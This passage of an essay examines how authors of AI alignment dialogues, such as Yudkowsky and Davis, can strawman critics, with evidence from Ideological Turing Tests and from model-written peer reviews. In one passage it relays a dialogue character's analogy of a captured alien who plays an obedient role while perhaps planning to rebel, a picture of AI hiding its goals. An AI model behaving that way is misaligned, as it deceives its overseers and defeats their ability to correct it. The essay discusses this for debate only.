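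Yudkowsky had nearly made the same mistake. In a discussion of whether connecting brains to computers would greatly increase intelligence, someone cited a novel by Vernor Vinge in which the most advanced character, Tunç Blumenthal, doesn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that Tunç was fictional. The book showed only that Vinge had chosen to write the character that way, perhaps for reasons unrelated to his own forecast.

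Yudkowsky also pointed out that an author has to choose one course of events for a story, even if the characters don't know what will happen next. So a theorist who puts the chance of some disaster at 60% has to write a story in which it happens or one in which it doesn't, and neither outcome conveys the 60% estimate. Davis avoided this by ending his dialogue between Doomimir and Simplicia with a question to the audience.

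An invented ending should not count as evidence for a view. If the writer would have written the same ending whether or not the view was true, the likelihood ratio is 1 and, by the odds rule, the odds do not change. Yudkowsky made the same point against devil's advocacy. A reader later accused him of generalising from fictional evidence in his own dialogue, "On Fleshling Safety".

Dialogues without a plot have the same problem, because a concession is an invented event too. When a critic character says "I hadn't thought of that", the author has learned nothing about what a real opponent would say. A dialogue can still include real evidence. In the example about the instruction-following assistant, the critic reported an actual experiment on OpenAI's o3, whose result the author didn't control. The author would have had no reason to give up the original claim if the experiment and its result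 had been imaginary.

### Evidence that writing can lower confidence

Some research suggests that writing the critic's lines could weaken a writer's confidence instead. In *Counterattitudinal Advocacy as a Means of Enhancing Instructional Effectiveness*, Miller, Wozniak and colleagues studied introductory psychology students who held mistaken beliefs about the subject. Some wrote an essay defending the scientifically accepted position against their own belief, and others read one. Writing changed more minds than reading or ordinary teaching. Older experiments suggest that this works much better when people choose to write against their own view than when they are made to, and people who write dialogues are volunteers.

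In an experiment with 160 first-year students, essays arguing against the students' own view changed their attitudes more if they covered both sides, whether the students wrote the essays or read them. This is hopeful for dialogue writers because it suggests that the replies in a dialogue may not cancel the effect. But these essays discussed both sides in order to argue against the student's view, while a dialogue may give the writer's own view the last word.

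In four experiments, people who resisted a persuasive message but thought they had done it badly, for example because their counterarguments seemed weak, became less certain of their opinion and easier to persuade the next time. A writer should likewise become less certain when the favoured speaker in a dialogue barely manages to answer the critic. But the writer has to notice that the replies are weak, and Trouche and colleagues' experiments suggest this is hard when the arguments are your own.

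The evidence is therefore mixed, and no study seems to have measured whether writing constructed dialogues makes people overconfident. Nemeth's participants read objections, Schwardmann's debaters argued one side, and McGuire's students refuted objections that he supplied. Zavala and Kuhn asked students to write dialogues but studied how the students argued, not whether their confidence was justified.

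The missing experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Researchers could choose disputed questions whose answers they know but the participants don't, and randomly assign people to write a dialogue, write a one-sided essay or do something unrelated. Participants would give a probability before and after the task, and the researchers would check whether those who became more confident were also right more often. An author working alone can't check a claim about AI systems that don't exist yet, but can at least record a probability before and after writing the dialogue. If it rises from 50% to 75%, the author should be able to point to a fact or argument in the dialogue that would have surprised them at the start.

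## What happened when real opponents answered alignment dialogues?

Once a dialogue is published, real opponents can say whether the critic character speaks for them. Three alignment dialogues have drawn enough replies for readers to compare the critic with the real opponents. The best documented is Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (December 2021), whose critic is named after a real foundation. Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, replied three weeks later.

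### Imaginary OpenPhil and the real one

The dialogue attacks a forecast Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Scott Alexander explains her method in *Biological Anchors* (2022). Cotra used figures from biology to estimate how many arithmetic operations it would take to train an AI about as capable as a person. One estimate, the brain's presumed speed multiplied by the length of a childhood, was about 10^24 operations. Another, the total computation done by every nervous system in evolutionary history, was about 10^41. She then worked out when somebody could afford the training, assuming that better algorithms would reduce the number of operations needed, computing would get cheaper and companies would spend more. Her combined estimate was a 10% chance that somebody could do so by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

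Yudkowsky's favoured speaker, who shares his name, says that brains and AIs use computation so differently that you can learn almost nothing about one from the other. Karnofsky (2021), in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, answers that most of the criticism concerns assumptions that Cotra explicitly didn't make. About half of his reply is quotations, because he thinks critics often misdescribe what they criticise.

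One such assumption is that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, will produce AGI. Imaginary OpenPhil is sure of this and says that "now we've got the paradigm which will actually be used to create AGI". The favoured speaker replies that deep learning is definitely not the last method anyone will find, and probably not the most efficient. But Cotra had a section on what would follow if somebody built AGI another way. She argued that her median could still be useful, because once one route is affordable, somebody may take either that route or a cheaper one. By that reasoning her dates would tend to be too late, as Yudkowsky also believed. She thought other considerations would tend to make them too early, so she treated the result as a rough central estimate.

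The dialogue does include the real foundation's better argument, but only briefly. Imaginary OpenPhil asks whether the calculation at least gives "a soft upper bound" on the computation needed. The favoured speaker replies that this assumes the method would work at all. He suspects that the language models of the day, scaled to the size of a brain, would stop improving at roughly the level he expected of GPT-4, which OpenAI hadn't yet released.

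The critic never disputes this, although Karnofsky would have. He valued Cotra's method mainly for putting bounds on the date, and he found no other passage in the dialogue about this use. He thought that something fairly close to those language models, with enough computing power and decades of further innovation, was a strong contender. Yudkowsky had called the assumption tentative and probably false, but Karnofsky called a slightly modified version "tentative and probably true".

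Imaginary OpenPhil instead points out that Yudkowsky is inconsistent in saying both that the calculation doesn't even give an upper bound and that its date is predictably too late. The favoured speaker admits that "there's some justice to that", now that he has come to write it out, and splits his claim in two. The biological estimate gives very little information about when AGI will arrive, and separately, his own view of AI leads him to expect it sooner. Yudkowsky seems to have learned something here by writing his critic's objections.

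### Where the character and the foundation disagreed

Imaginary OpenPhil's view of Hans Moravec's 1988 forecast is nearly the opposite of the real foundation's. Moravec, a roboticist, predicted that AI would match people by about 2010. Imaginary OpenPhil calls this a vast underestimate and suggests that Moravec was "motivatedly credulous". Karnofsky thought the prediction was impressive, because most people in 1988 didn't expect anything like it. He expected transformative AI around 2060, so an error of a few decades seemed small for a technology that nobody knew how to build. If they had talked in 1990, he would have given a later date than Moravec's, but only out of general caution.

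The dialogue also emphasizes Platt's law, a half-joking rule that every forecast puts AGI thirty years away. Imaginary OpenPhil concedes that its forecast was exactly thirty years away. Karnofsky's median was forty years, and he knew people who had read the same analysis and estimated fifteen or less. Matthew Barnett, whose results Alexander reproduces, fitted a line to past forecasts and found that it didn't match the law well. It matched better after he dropped every prediction later than 2100, which he admitted was arbitrary.

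Other replies probably needed a believer in the method to work them out. The favoured speaker points out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict AGI for the year in which a computer could draw 20 watts. His opponent at that point, a character called Somebody, agrees that this would be absurd and merely resents the comparison. Karnofsky replied that he would be interested in a forecast based on power if AI had improved steadily as it used more power, if it had shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's level of power, and if nobody had a better measure. He thought computation met conditions of this kind and power didn't, so the comparison failed.

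Yudkowsky distinguished the foundation from its worst supporters. Humbali, who keeps asking "what if you're wrong?", is a separate character, and when Imaginary OpenPhil asks whether it is supposed to argue like him, the answer is "Good heavens, no!" Yudkowsky explains that he had recently met somebody who argued rather like Humbali. Karnofsky accepted the distinction and suspected that much of the dialogue was a reaction to such people. A weak argument isn't a strawman if you attribute it only to someone who made it. But readers may still associate Humbali with the foundation because both appear in the same dialogue.

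### A line the author couldn't write

At one point Yudkowsky gives up on predicting his critic. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed every two or three years. Yudkowsky thinks this implies that someone could have used the techniques of 2006 to play Go at a professional level, with only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players. Imaginary OpenPhil insists that its model fits the past very well. The favoured speaker asks how, but in place of an answer there is a note that "Eliezer cannot predict what they will say here", and the favoured speaker then says he isn't convinced.

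Alexander quotes several answers from the comments. Carl Shulman argued that hardware deserved most of a forecaster's attention, because computing power had grown by many orders of magnitude and human research effort by only a few. Vanessa Kosoy, much like Yudkowsky, asked whether the search methods of old chess programs could match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra computing. Mark Xu suggested that more computing helps each method within a certain range and hardly helps beyond it. In his view, new methods mostly widen that range, so people can use computing power that older methods would have wasted.

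Paul Christiano's chess data suggested that modern software could have won the 1995 world computer championship with about 50 times less computing than the winner used, while modern hardware could have cut spending on computing by a factor of more than 1,000. By that measure, hardware mattered far more. But software matters far more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old programs can't play that well however much computing they get. Yudkowsky's Go example is also about reaching a later standard, which favours his side. A critic who knew the chess results could have pointed this out, though Cotra's defenders would then have had to explain why matching the earlier standard was the right comparison.

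### Readers who defended Yudkowsky

Some readers thought Karnofsky had missed the point too. One commenter on *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* said that evolution and human researchers take different paths through the space of possible designs, so the computation needed for one is no guide to the computation needed for the other unless someone shows that the two are related. The commenter said Karnofsky had assumed that human research would be at least as quick. A reply said that the comparison with evolution was a minor part of Cotra's method, used mainly as an upper bound. It added that even when two processes are very different, it can be reasonable to guess that one won't need more computation than the other.

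Another reader complained that this defence had picked out Yudkowsky's weakest points, and thought his strongest was that Cotra gave too much weight to scaling up existing models. So even people who sympathised with Yudkowsky couldn't agree on what his main argument was. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum blamed the dialogue form itself, finding it open to abuse. They wanted key premises in a numbered list and a clear statement of how sure the author was.

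The favoured speaker also missed an objection that would have helped him. A commenter called greghb argued that computing power isn't enough, because an AI also needs suitable data and environments to learn from, and that nobody knew what those would be for general intelligence. Someone who still found Cotra's final numbers reasonable called this one of the most compelling objections to her method, and stronger than the ones Yudkowsky focused on.

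### Yudkowsky asks people to contradict him

Yudkowsky (2025) returned to the subject in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* on 20 December 2025, almost exactly four years after Karnofsky's reply. People had been asking him privately what he thought of effective altruism, the movement Open Philanthropy belonged to, and he felt guilty about criticising it without giving anyone a chance to respond. He believed that the foundation and its allies in Oxford had expected AGI in about thirty years, with less than a 10% chance of ruin, and that these beliefs had controlled funding. He said he would change his mind if shown evidence that people with more alarming views had directed substantial funds before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, or that the foundation had put its reputation behind such views.

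Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, cited figures from 2017, when he had asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to plot their beliefs about when AGI would arrive. Their eight median dates ran from 2024 to 2079, and the middle of the group was 2034. Ord concluded that Yudkowsky was wrong about Oxford. Owen Cotton-Barratt thought Yudkowsky was right about the direction in which the others' beliefs differed from his, but overstated how far. Cotton-Barratt considered Cotra's report an earnest attempt to reason in public, and useful even where he disagreed with it. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't doubt their earnestness, but thought they had underestimated how hard it is to form beliefs that aren't influenced by what pleases funders and friends.

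Replies to the LessWrong version of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* were mixed. One commenter with some inside knowledge agreed that "30 years and 10%" was a fair summary of the foundation's beliefs around 2020, but denied that the foundation had set out to promote those beliefs. The commenter also denied that they made much difference to grants for technical research, since people who want to have an effect tend to plan for scenarios in which AI comes soon. Another cited a 2016 statement by Karnofsky that he gave AI such high priority partly because he put the chance of AGI within twenty years above 10%. An engineer who had worked on a later forecast for the foundation, with shorter timelines, said that its basic model already existed in December 2021, the month Yudkowsky published his dialogue.

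None of this changed Yudkowsky's mind on the main point. He said that sponsoring and citing Cotra's work reflected badly on the foundation. He also said that his dialogue was clearly correct in retrospect, but that it had achieved roughly nothing, as he had expected.

Yudkowsky partly conceded a smaller point. He had suggested that a team of professional forecasters told the foundation what it wanted to hear when they predicted slow progress. Somebody pointed out that in 2022 those forecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, whereas Cotra had predicted runs costing $1 billion by 2025. Forecasters who wanted to please the foundation would have given higher numbers. Yudkowsky still found his explanation plausible, but said he should think it somewhat more likely that they had been honestly wrong. A critic he had invented couldn't have made this correction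 unless he already knew the figures.

### How the forecasts look now

Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, thinks that a date in the 2050s is no longer plausible and that most of the discussion now ranges from the late 2020s to the 2040s. Cotra was roughly right about how fast spending would grow and how fast computing would get cheaper, but she greatly underestimated progress in algorithms. She expected them to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient each year. When John Crox put recent figures into an updated version of her model, it gave a date of 2030.

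On present evidence, Yudkowsky was therefore right about the direction of the error, but not quite for the reason he stressed. The speaker he favoured in his dialogue expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, and Alexander sees no such shift so far. Language models have advanced well beyond GPT-4, partly because developers now let them compute for longer before answering, but Alexander considers that change too small to count as the shift Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky's argument allowed for this outcome, since it held that AGI would come early if either deep learning succeeded quickly or somebody found something better. Alexander calls that reasoning "basically on the mark".

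The favoured speaker had joked that Cotra's allowance for algorithms was a dial she could turn until the answer came out at thirty years, and that allowance was the number that turned out to be wrong. But he denied that progress would take that form, and Imaginary OpenPhil never asked which number he would have used, a question that might have led them to the real mistake.

Not everyone accepts that Cotra was wrong. Barnett, replying to Yudkowsky, pointed out that she was forecasting "transformative AI", which she defined as AI that makes the world economy grow about ten times faster, or 20% to 30% a year. Imaginary OpenPhil talks about AGI, which many people would recognise much sooner. Barnett's own median for Cotra's milestone was about 2045, so he didn't think events had refuted her. A commenter on LessWrong took Yudkowsky's bets and remarks to imply a median between 2028 and 2030. The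 commenter reckoned that Yudkowsky will have done better than Cotra if an AI able to kill everyone and run the economy by itself arrives before 2037, and worse if it arrives later. The commenter put the chance of it arriving before 2037 at 55%.

### Doomimir's deleted line

Davis's *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, the first in a series of dialogues that began in 2023, doesn't name its opponents, but the character Doomimir makes arguments familiar from Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. A reader who had skimmed it thought Davis would fail an Ideological Turing Test for one of the two sides, and that one side's position was more imaginary than the other's. The reader offered to bet that Yudkowsky and Soares would disown one of Doomimir's lines.

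The line was about how language models that haven't yet been trained as assistants sometimes repeat the same phrase over and over. Simplicia says that when these models fail to imitate people, they also fail to do anything useful. Doomimir replies that this illustrates why alignment is hard, because the results look like garbage as soon as the model is given something unlike its training data. In the original version, he added that capabilities generalise further than alignment.

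Yudkowsky and Soares do say this. They mean that as an AI becomes more powerful, its skills will carry over to new situations but its good behaviour won't. Simplicia points out in her next speech that a model that can only repeat itself has lost its skills as well. Davis gave Doomimir a real argument where it didn't apply, then had Simplicia correct the mistake.

Davis agreed that the phrase had misrepresented the argument and deleted it. He kept the rest of the line because he thought it made a different and legitimate point, that output that looks wrong to a user may not be a mistake by the standard the model learned from. Someone in the same discussion, who had read Yudkowsky's list of reasons for pessimism and some of Soares's essays, asked where to find a clear explanation of the original claim. The objecting reader couldn't name one likely to persuade a sceptic, and said that most people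 who had tried Soares's essay on the subject hadn't understood it. It is hard to write an opponent's best argument when even their supporters don't know where to find it. The bet would have been more informative than the edit, since only Yudkowsky and Soares could say what they would have said.

LessWrong's curators, who choose posts to recommend, gave the dialogue a mixed review. One felt both speakers were partly strawmen, but often sympathised with both perspectives and found the dialogue useful for understanding how they differ.

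Doomimir makes a serious argument too. He asks Simplicia to imagine a captured alien who has to act in a play. The alien learns her lines and plays an obedient character, but the director can't tell from the script whether she plans to rebel after the show. Simplicia answers that the alien had her own goals before learning the part, but Simplicia doesn't think current language models are using their intelligence to hide goals like that. Doomimir might well have asked how she could know that about the models.

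### Trapaucius and the real optimists

In October 2025 Yudkowsky published "On Fleshling Safety", in which two machines, Klurl and Trapaucius, argue about whether creatures made of flesh could be dangerous. Their names play on those of two robot inventors in Stanisław Lem's stories. The machines stand in for people today, and the fleshlings stand in for AI. Trapaucius is confident that the fleshlings will obey, because he thinks minds are naturally obedient, but Klurl doubts it.

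A commenter objected that people who are optimistic about alignment don't argue what Trapaucius argues. Their case is about training and pretraining, and Simplicia makes a version of it in *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*. She says that developers choose the data as well as the training procedure, and that learning from a vast record of how people do things could make an AI want what its users want. She also mentions a small network that learned to add on a 59-hour clock. It trained on 80% of the possible sums and got the rest right, although other rules would have fitted the examples equally well. Doomimir answers that any clever AI will be able to predict what people do, whatever its own goals are. Simplicia may be wrong, but Klurl could refute everything Trapaucius says without addressing her argument.

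Readers also complained that the plot provides fictional evidence for Klurl's side by making his guesses about the fleshlings come true. Klurl's defenders said he is only arguing against overconfidence. If so, he doesn't need to know what the fleshlings will do, only that Trapaucius has no good reason to be so sure. That is a fair defence of Klurl's reasoning, but it makes the plot unnecessary, since Trapaucius would have been just as overconfident if the fleshlings had turned out to be harmless.

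Whether Trapaucius is a strawman depends on whom he represents. If some people think that minds obey by nature, he may represent them fairly, as Humbali represents the person Yudkowsky had met. But his defeat doesn't answer people whose argument rests on the effects of training.

Critics have made a related complaint about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Soares, saying that it uses invented dialogues in place of evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, published on the website of the AI company Mechanize, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticise the book. They explain that they want to engage with people who say their work will destroy the world, but that the AI safety community has no standard argument or single text to answer. They therefore chose to respond to Yudkowsky, as the community's central figure. Yudkowsky had taken a similar shortcut when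 he treated one report as representing Open Philanthropy, and people who fear AI for other reasons could raise the same objection as Karnofsky.

### What the cases have in common

The imagined critics' views had some basis in real ones. Imaginary OpenPhil mentions the upper bound, and Doomimir's deleted phrase was a real claim. The more common problem was that a good argument got only one turn or came up where it didn't apply. Real opponents also questioned things both characters took for granted, such as what Cotra was forecasting and whether Moravec had done badly.

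These three dialogues are not a fair sample, because this section covers only dialogues that drew replies, and people have less reason to reply to a dialogue that represents them well. All three were also published, and were written partly to explain or persuade. Someone practising in private has less reason to make the favoured speaker look good, and may let the critic win more often. But private practice has no readers, so nobody would have told Davis to cut the phrase or filled in the line that Yudkowsky couldn't write.

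## How can a writer find out whether the critic is a strawman?

A writer who would rather hear complaints like Karnofsky's before publishing can try out the critic's lines on people who hold the critic's view.

The best-known way to find out is the Ideological Turing Test, which the economist Bryan Caplan proposed as a bet on Econlib (2011). He named it after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person in conversation. Paul Krugman, another economist, had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think, but that conservatives can't do the same for liberals. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join a chat room with five randomly chosen liberals who had doctorates in social science. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among five libertarians, and Caplan bet that he would fool more voters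 than Krugman.

Caplan added that the comparison should be between people in the same field, since an economist's failure to explain a philosopher's views would show little. For an alignment dialogue, that means comparing the critic with researchers who hold the opposing view, not with whoever has posted it online.

### Running the test on a dialogue

A fictional critic can't take part in a live chat, but the writer can easily test the critic on paper. The writer takes five of the critic's speeches and five passages by real opponents, of similar length and on similar points. The writer then removes names and other giveaways, such as links or remarks addressed to the favoured speaker, and shuffles the ten passages. Judges who hold the critic's view and haven't read the dialogue try to pick out the five invented ones.

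A judge who guesses will find 2.5 of the five speeches on average. Half of all guessers will find at least three, and about one in ten will find four or five, so a single judge's score means very little. Three judges who guess will find 7.5 of 15 on average, but they will find nine or more 24% of the time. Thirty judges who guess will find 90 or more of 150, which is the same 60%, less than once in a thousand tries. A score close to guessing is also weak evidence when the panel is small, because three judges could easily find only seven or eight speeches even if a large panel would find 60%.

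More judges can't fix every problem, since they all read the same five speeches and may all notice the same odd phrase. With a small panel, the judges' reasons are more useful than their scores. *Imitation is the Sincerest Form of Argument*, by a religion blogger who writes as palladias, describes tests in which Christians and atheists imitated each other. One Catholic did very well posing as an atheist because many atheist judges assumed that no Christian would like a certain webcomic, so the result is weak evidence of how well the Catholic understood atheism.

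The test includes genuine passages because judges also mistake real believers for impostors. In *Intellectual Turing Test Results*, a blogger who supports the social justice movement reports convincing 75% of readers that the blogger opposed it. Among the entries by real supporters, the same blogger's sincere entry tied for the one readers most often thought was fake, perhaps because the blogger had written it in a hurry.

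The choice of which speeches to test also matters. In her first year, palladias set questions whose answers were easy to guess, and the Christians imitated atheists well. The next year she asked stranger questions and got more varied answers, and several atheists mistook one another for fakes. A writer should therefore test speeches from late in the dialogue, where the critic has to answer a reply, as well as opening objections that anyone could have copied.

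### Experiments with the test

In such tests, people have often imitated their opponents better than one might expect. Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, recruited 600 people from opposite sides of disputes about veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each gave three reasons that someone on each side might offer. Another 1,200 people rated how much they agreed with the reasons, without knowing which side had written them. An imitation passed if people who held the view agreed with it at least as much as they did, on average, with reasons from their own side. About 54% of the imitations passed for vaccines, 65% for Brexit and 71% for veganism.

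The researchers had made passing a little easier by putting every reason into the first person and removing insults. Someone had described vaccine refusers as idiots who think they will become magnetic, but the raters saw only "I think I will become magnetic". Anyone testing a critic character should leave the insults in, because they are part of what makes it a strawman. Brand and colleagues also found that people who said they often read about the topic, or often discussed it with opponents, were no more likely to pass. These self-reports may be inaccurate, but they are a reason not to assume that a well-read author can skip the test.

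In *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test*, Mastroianni, Dana and Nichols asked readers to identify impostors, as Caplan had suggested. In 2019 they had 902 people write at least 100 words on why they were a Republican or a Democrat, and about half of them were lying. Another 746 people each judged sixteen statements and did no better than chance, even on statements supposedly from their own party. The writers couldn't predict how many readers they would fool, so an author's feeling that the critic sounds right is probably weak evidence that the critic isn't a strawman. A statistical model classified about 70% of the statements correctly, so the fakes did differ from the real ones in ways that readers missed.

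A hundred words is fairly easy to fake, though, and the readers couldn't ask questions. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity*, had some students argue by live chat and others only write statements, either for their own side or for the opposite one. Judges decided who had argued best and who was pretending, and students earned more for doing well at both. Among the 203 students in the analysis, those who argued the opposite side moved towards it, and some of that shift remained about two weeks later. They also felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them. This warmth at first increased most among those who only wrote, but it lasted only among those who debated. The comparison between writing and debating is weak because the researchers ran the writing sessions later, shortly after the 2024 US presidential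 election. How convincing the students were did not predict how much their attitudes changed, so the benefit may come from preparing the case rather than from passing the test.

An earlier experiment was less encouraging. In *The straw man effect* (2022), Yeomans offered rewards to supporters and opponents of Obamacare, the US health care law, for describing the most common arguments on both sides. Participants weren't very good at imitating their opponents or at recognising imitations. Those who knew more about politics were better at describing their own side's arguments, but no better at describing the other side's. This is a warning for alignment theorists, whose expertise may lie mostly in their own side's arguments.

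The imitations of arguments about Obamacare were also milder than the real arguments. By contrast, in a 1972 experiment that Caplan describes on Econlib (2013), opponents of war clearly exaggerated how extreme its typical supporter was. A writer who checks only for exaggeration could therefore miss a critic who is too mild, such as one who has minor doubts about a training method but stands in for people who think the whole approach is hopeless.

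### Why passing is not enough

A critic can sound like a real opponent and still miss the best objection. *The Ideological Turing Test* measured whether people knew what the other side would say, and its instructions deliberately didn't ask for the best reason. In the dialogue about the instruction-following assistant, the critic's weak opening line, that training might fail, could well pass such a test because plenty of real people say it. A critic could fool every judge without raising the much stronger objection about an approval-seeking assistant.

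*Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), a paper on fallacies, calls the accurate presentation of a weak argument a "weak man", and an argument that nobody makes a "hollow man". An Ideological Turing Test has a fair chance of exposing a hollow man but is much less likely to expose a weak man, because the judges may have heard real people make that argument.

The judges may not know the best arguments for their own side. *Fooling the Victim* (Stevens, 2021) argues that people who never fully worked out their reasons, or have forgotten some of them, can be fooled by a strawman of their own view. Judges who have defended the view in detail are a better choice. After they make their picks, the writer can ask them what points they would have made that are missing from all ten passages.

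### Steelmanning and its critics

A writer who wants the strongest objection instead of a typical one can try to build a steelman. Suppose a real opponent says that a language model can't be dangerous because it only predicts text. The writer might strengthen this to the claim that a system trained to imitate people has no reason to develop goals that people lack. The writer may learn more by answering the stronger argument, but refuting it might not change the opponent's mind.

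In *ITT-passing and civility are good; “charity” is bad; steelmanning is niche* (2022), Rob Bensinger of MIRI objected to making a habit of replacing someone's belief with a better one. He argued that what a person believes is a factual question, and that replacing the belief makes it harder to understand the person and harder for anyone to notice that the original was wrong. He preferred that people try to describe each other's reasoning correctly, without trying to copy each other's jargon, and look for what would change their minds.

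Bensinger quoted two people whose arguments others had steelmanned. Karnofsky wrote in 2017 that steelmanned versions of his arguments "rarely resemble my actual views". Yudkowsky said that people who want to invent better arguments should go ahead, but "don't drag the other person into it". In 2021, Karnofsky made much the same complaint about Yudkowsky's Imaginary OpenPhil.

Davis, whose own dialogue a reader had expected to fail an Ideological Turing Test, took the opposite side in *On the Contrary, Steelmanning Is Normal; ITT-Passing Is Niche* in January 2024. He usually wants to learn about the world, not about other people's beliefs. He couldn't pass as a believer in extrasensory perception, and he doesn't think learning how would be a good use of his time. He also doesn't want critics to have to pass as him before they point out his mistakes, because he would hear about fewer of them.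 If a criticism is flawed but a repaired version would expose a real weakness, he wants to repair it, much as a programmer accepts a colleague's suggestion with a few changes.

Davis conceded that some people who think they are improving an argument are making it worse, and he recommended the Ideological Turing Test for them. Bensinger approved of steelmen as a way to think of new possibilities. Their views are closer than the titles of their pieces suggest. One commenter on Davis's post sensibly proposed steelmanning positions and using the Ideological Turing Test for people.

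Both were writing mainly about conversations, where the other person can interrupt to say that the improved argument isn't theirs, or isn't an improvement. A critic character can't do that, so Davis's exception probably applies to dialogue writers more often than he would expect it to in a discussion.

The right standard depends on the dialogue's purpose. An author who wants to predict what critics will say, for example before giving a talk or answering a particular organisation, needs a critic who could pass the test. So does anyone who attributes the critic's lines to a real person. An author who wants to know whether their own view is true needs the strongest objections, including ones that nobody has made. It still makes sense to start with what real opponents say, because the author can then check that the steelman's objections are at least as hard to answer as the published ones.

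### Cheaper checks

Few writers can find thirty judges. Another way to check a finished dialogue is to write a source beside each claim the critic makes. Walton's *The straw man fallacy* treats a strawman as a misrepresentation of someone's commitments, so checking for one requires some record of those commitments. Comparing each claim with its source will expose distortions, and the claims left without a source are the ones the author made up. An invented objection may be good, but the author shouldn't attribute it to anyone. This check won't catch a weak man, because weak arguments have sources too, and it can't show what the author failed to read.

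A real opponent can find what is missing if the author asks them to rewrite the critic's part. Hume wanted something like this from Elliot. Brand and colleagues quote the philosopher Daniel Dennett's rule that you should restate a view so well that its holder wishes they had put it that way. Asking for a rewrite is safer than asking for approval, given Stevens's warning that people may accept a poor version of their own view. The opponent should also be free to change what the critic concedes at the start.

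Two people who disagree can also write the same dialogue separately, each favouring their own side, and then exchange drafts. Each compares their critic with the other's favoured speaker. If an argument is central to one draft and absent from the other, the second writer has missed it. Each writer also sees which of their own arguments the other thought worth answering. This takes more work than a rewrite, but neither writer can adjust their case to fit the other's draft.

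A writer can check alone by rereading the replies after a few weeks as if a stranger had written them, but this can't supply an objection the writer still hasn't heard of.

Nobody seems to have tested any of these methods as ways of finding strawmen in a dialogue. *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* (2026) notes that comparatively few experiments have studied even the faithful restatement of an opponent's argument. Trouche and colleagues' experiments give rereading some indirect support. Gamba and colleagues' debate experiment is the closest to exchanging drafts, but it measured attitudes, not whether anyone discovered a missing argument. Citing sources and asking for a rewrite are just sensible advice. Researchers have run trials of the Ideological Turing Test, but on short political statements and lists of reasons, not on critics in alignment dialogues.

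### What a mentor can learn from a student's dialogue

In an essay, a student can write that some people worry training could fail and then move on, and a mentor can't tell whether the student was being brief or knew nothing more about the other side. In a dialogue, the student has to write what the critic says next. If the critic's second objection only rewords the first, the student probably doesn't have another.

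Before reading the dialogue, a mentor could list the objections they would raise, then mark each as answered, mentioned and dropped, or absent. The absent ones suggest what the student should read. The mentor could also ask about any objection that appears once and never returns, because the student may have found it uncomfortable or may not have seen its force. An early concession can reveal an assumption that the student doesn't know is controversial. If the favoured speaker's claim doesn't change over the dialogue, either it was very good from the start or the critic never addressed it.

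A student may have thought of a missing objection but cut it for length, or left it out because they supposed the favoured speaker had to win. The mentor can find out by raising it in conversation. A student who replies at once with a considered answer had probably met the objection before. One who needs a week has learned something they might never have found by writing the essay. The mentor can also ask for a second version in which the critic wins. If the new critic is much stronger, the student knew the objections and held them back.

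Zavala's results suggest that essays can also make students look worse than they are, so a mentor who sees only an essay might teach a student objections they already know. But a mentor who shares the student's view may not notice when a dialogue leaves out an objection, because neither of them has heard it. It therefore helps if someone who holds the opposing view also reads a few of the student's dialogues.

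## Can a language model play the critic?

An author who asks a chatbot to write the critic's lines doesn't have to recall every objection from memory. The chatbot's language model has learned from more text than anyone could read, including plenty by people who hold the opposing view. The model also isn't defending a theory, so its output may include an objection that the author would rather avoid.

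The author still has a lot of control. They choose the prompt, can ask for another objection if they dislike the first, and decide when to stop and who won. The model also isn't a real opponent, since it will switch sides on request. So it is more likely to help the author find objections they don't know than face ones they want to avoid.

### Do models find new objections?

The most detailed evidence comes from reviews of scientific papers. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Human referees wrote some of them, and three models wrote the rest. The models could read each paper's data and code and search the web, and could raise at most five criticisms per paper. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, whether it was significant and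 whether it came with enough evidence.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human referee for each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human referee for each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The models made more mistakes than the best referees, but the models' correct criticisms were more often important. Only GPT-5.2 reliably beat the best referees on the combined measure. The limit of five points may have helped the models, because human referees averaged almost nine points each, and some were bound to be minor. But newer models have since replaced all three.

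About 26% of the models' criticisms matched nothing the human referees had raised. The scientists rated 48% of these as correct, significant and well supported. So roughly one in eight of the models' criticisms was both new and serious, or about one for every two reviews. That is worth a few minutes' work, even though the author has to read about seven other criticisms for each one.

Asking several models helps less than asking several people. Criticisms from two models made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human referees. Together, the three models found fault with 83% of the things the humans had criticised, but they made only 46% of the humans' criticisms. The scientists also noticed that models often lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions, lost track of long papers and exaggerated small problems.

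Alignment arguments are a harder case because they often have no data or code to inspect. Even with scientific papers, two experts rating the same criticism agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

Authors might also worry that a model will invent its sources. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial of model-written reviews at AAAI-26, a large AI conference. Software checked 1,356 references from a sample of 100 reviews and matched 1,346 of them to real publications. But a model may misdescribe a real publication, so the author still has to read it.

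### Can a model speak for a particular opponent?

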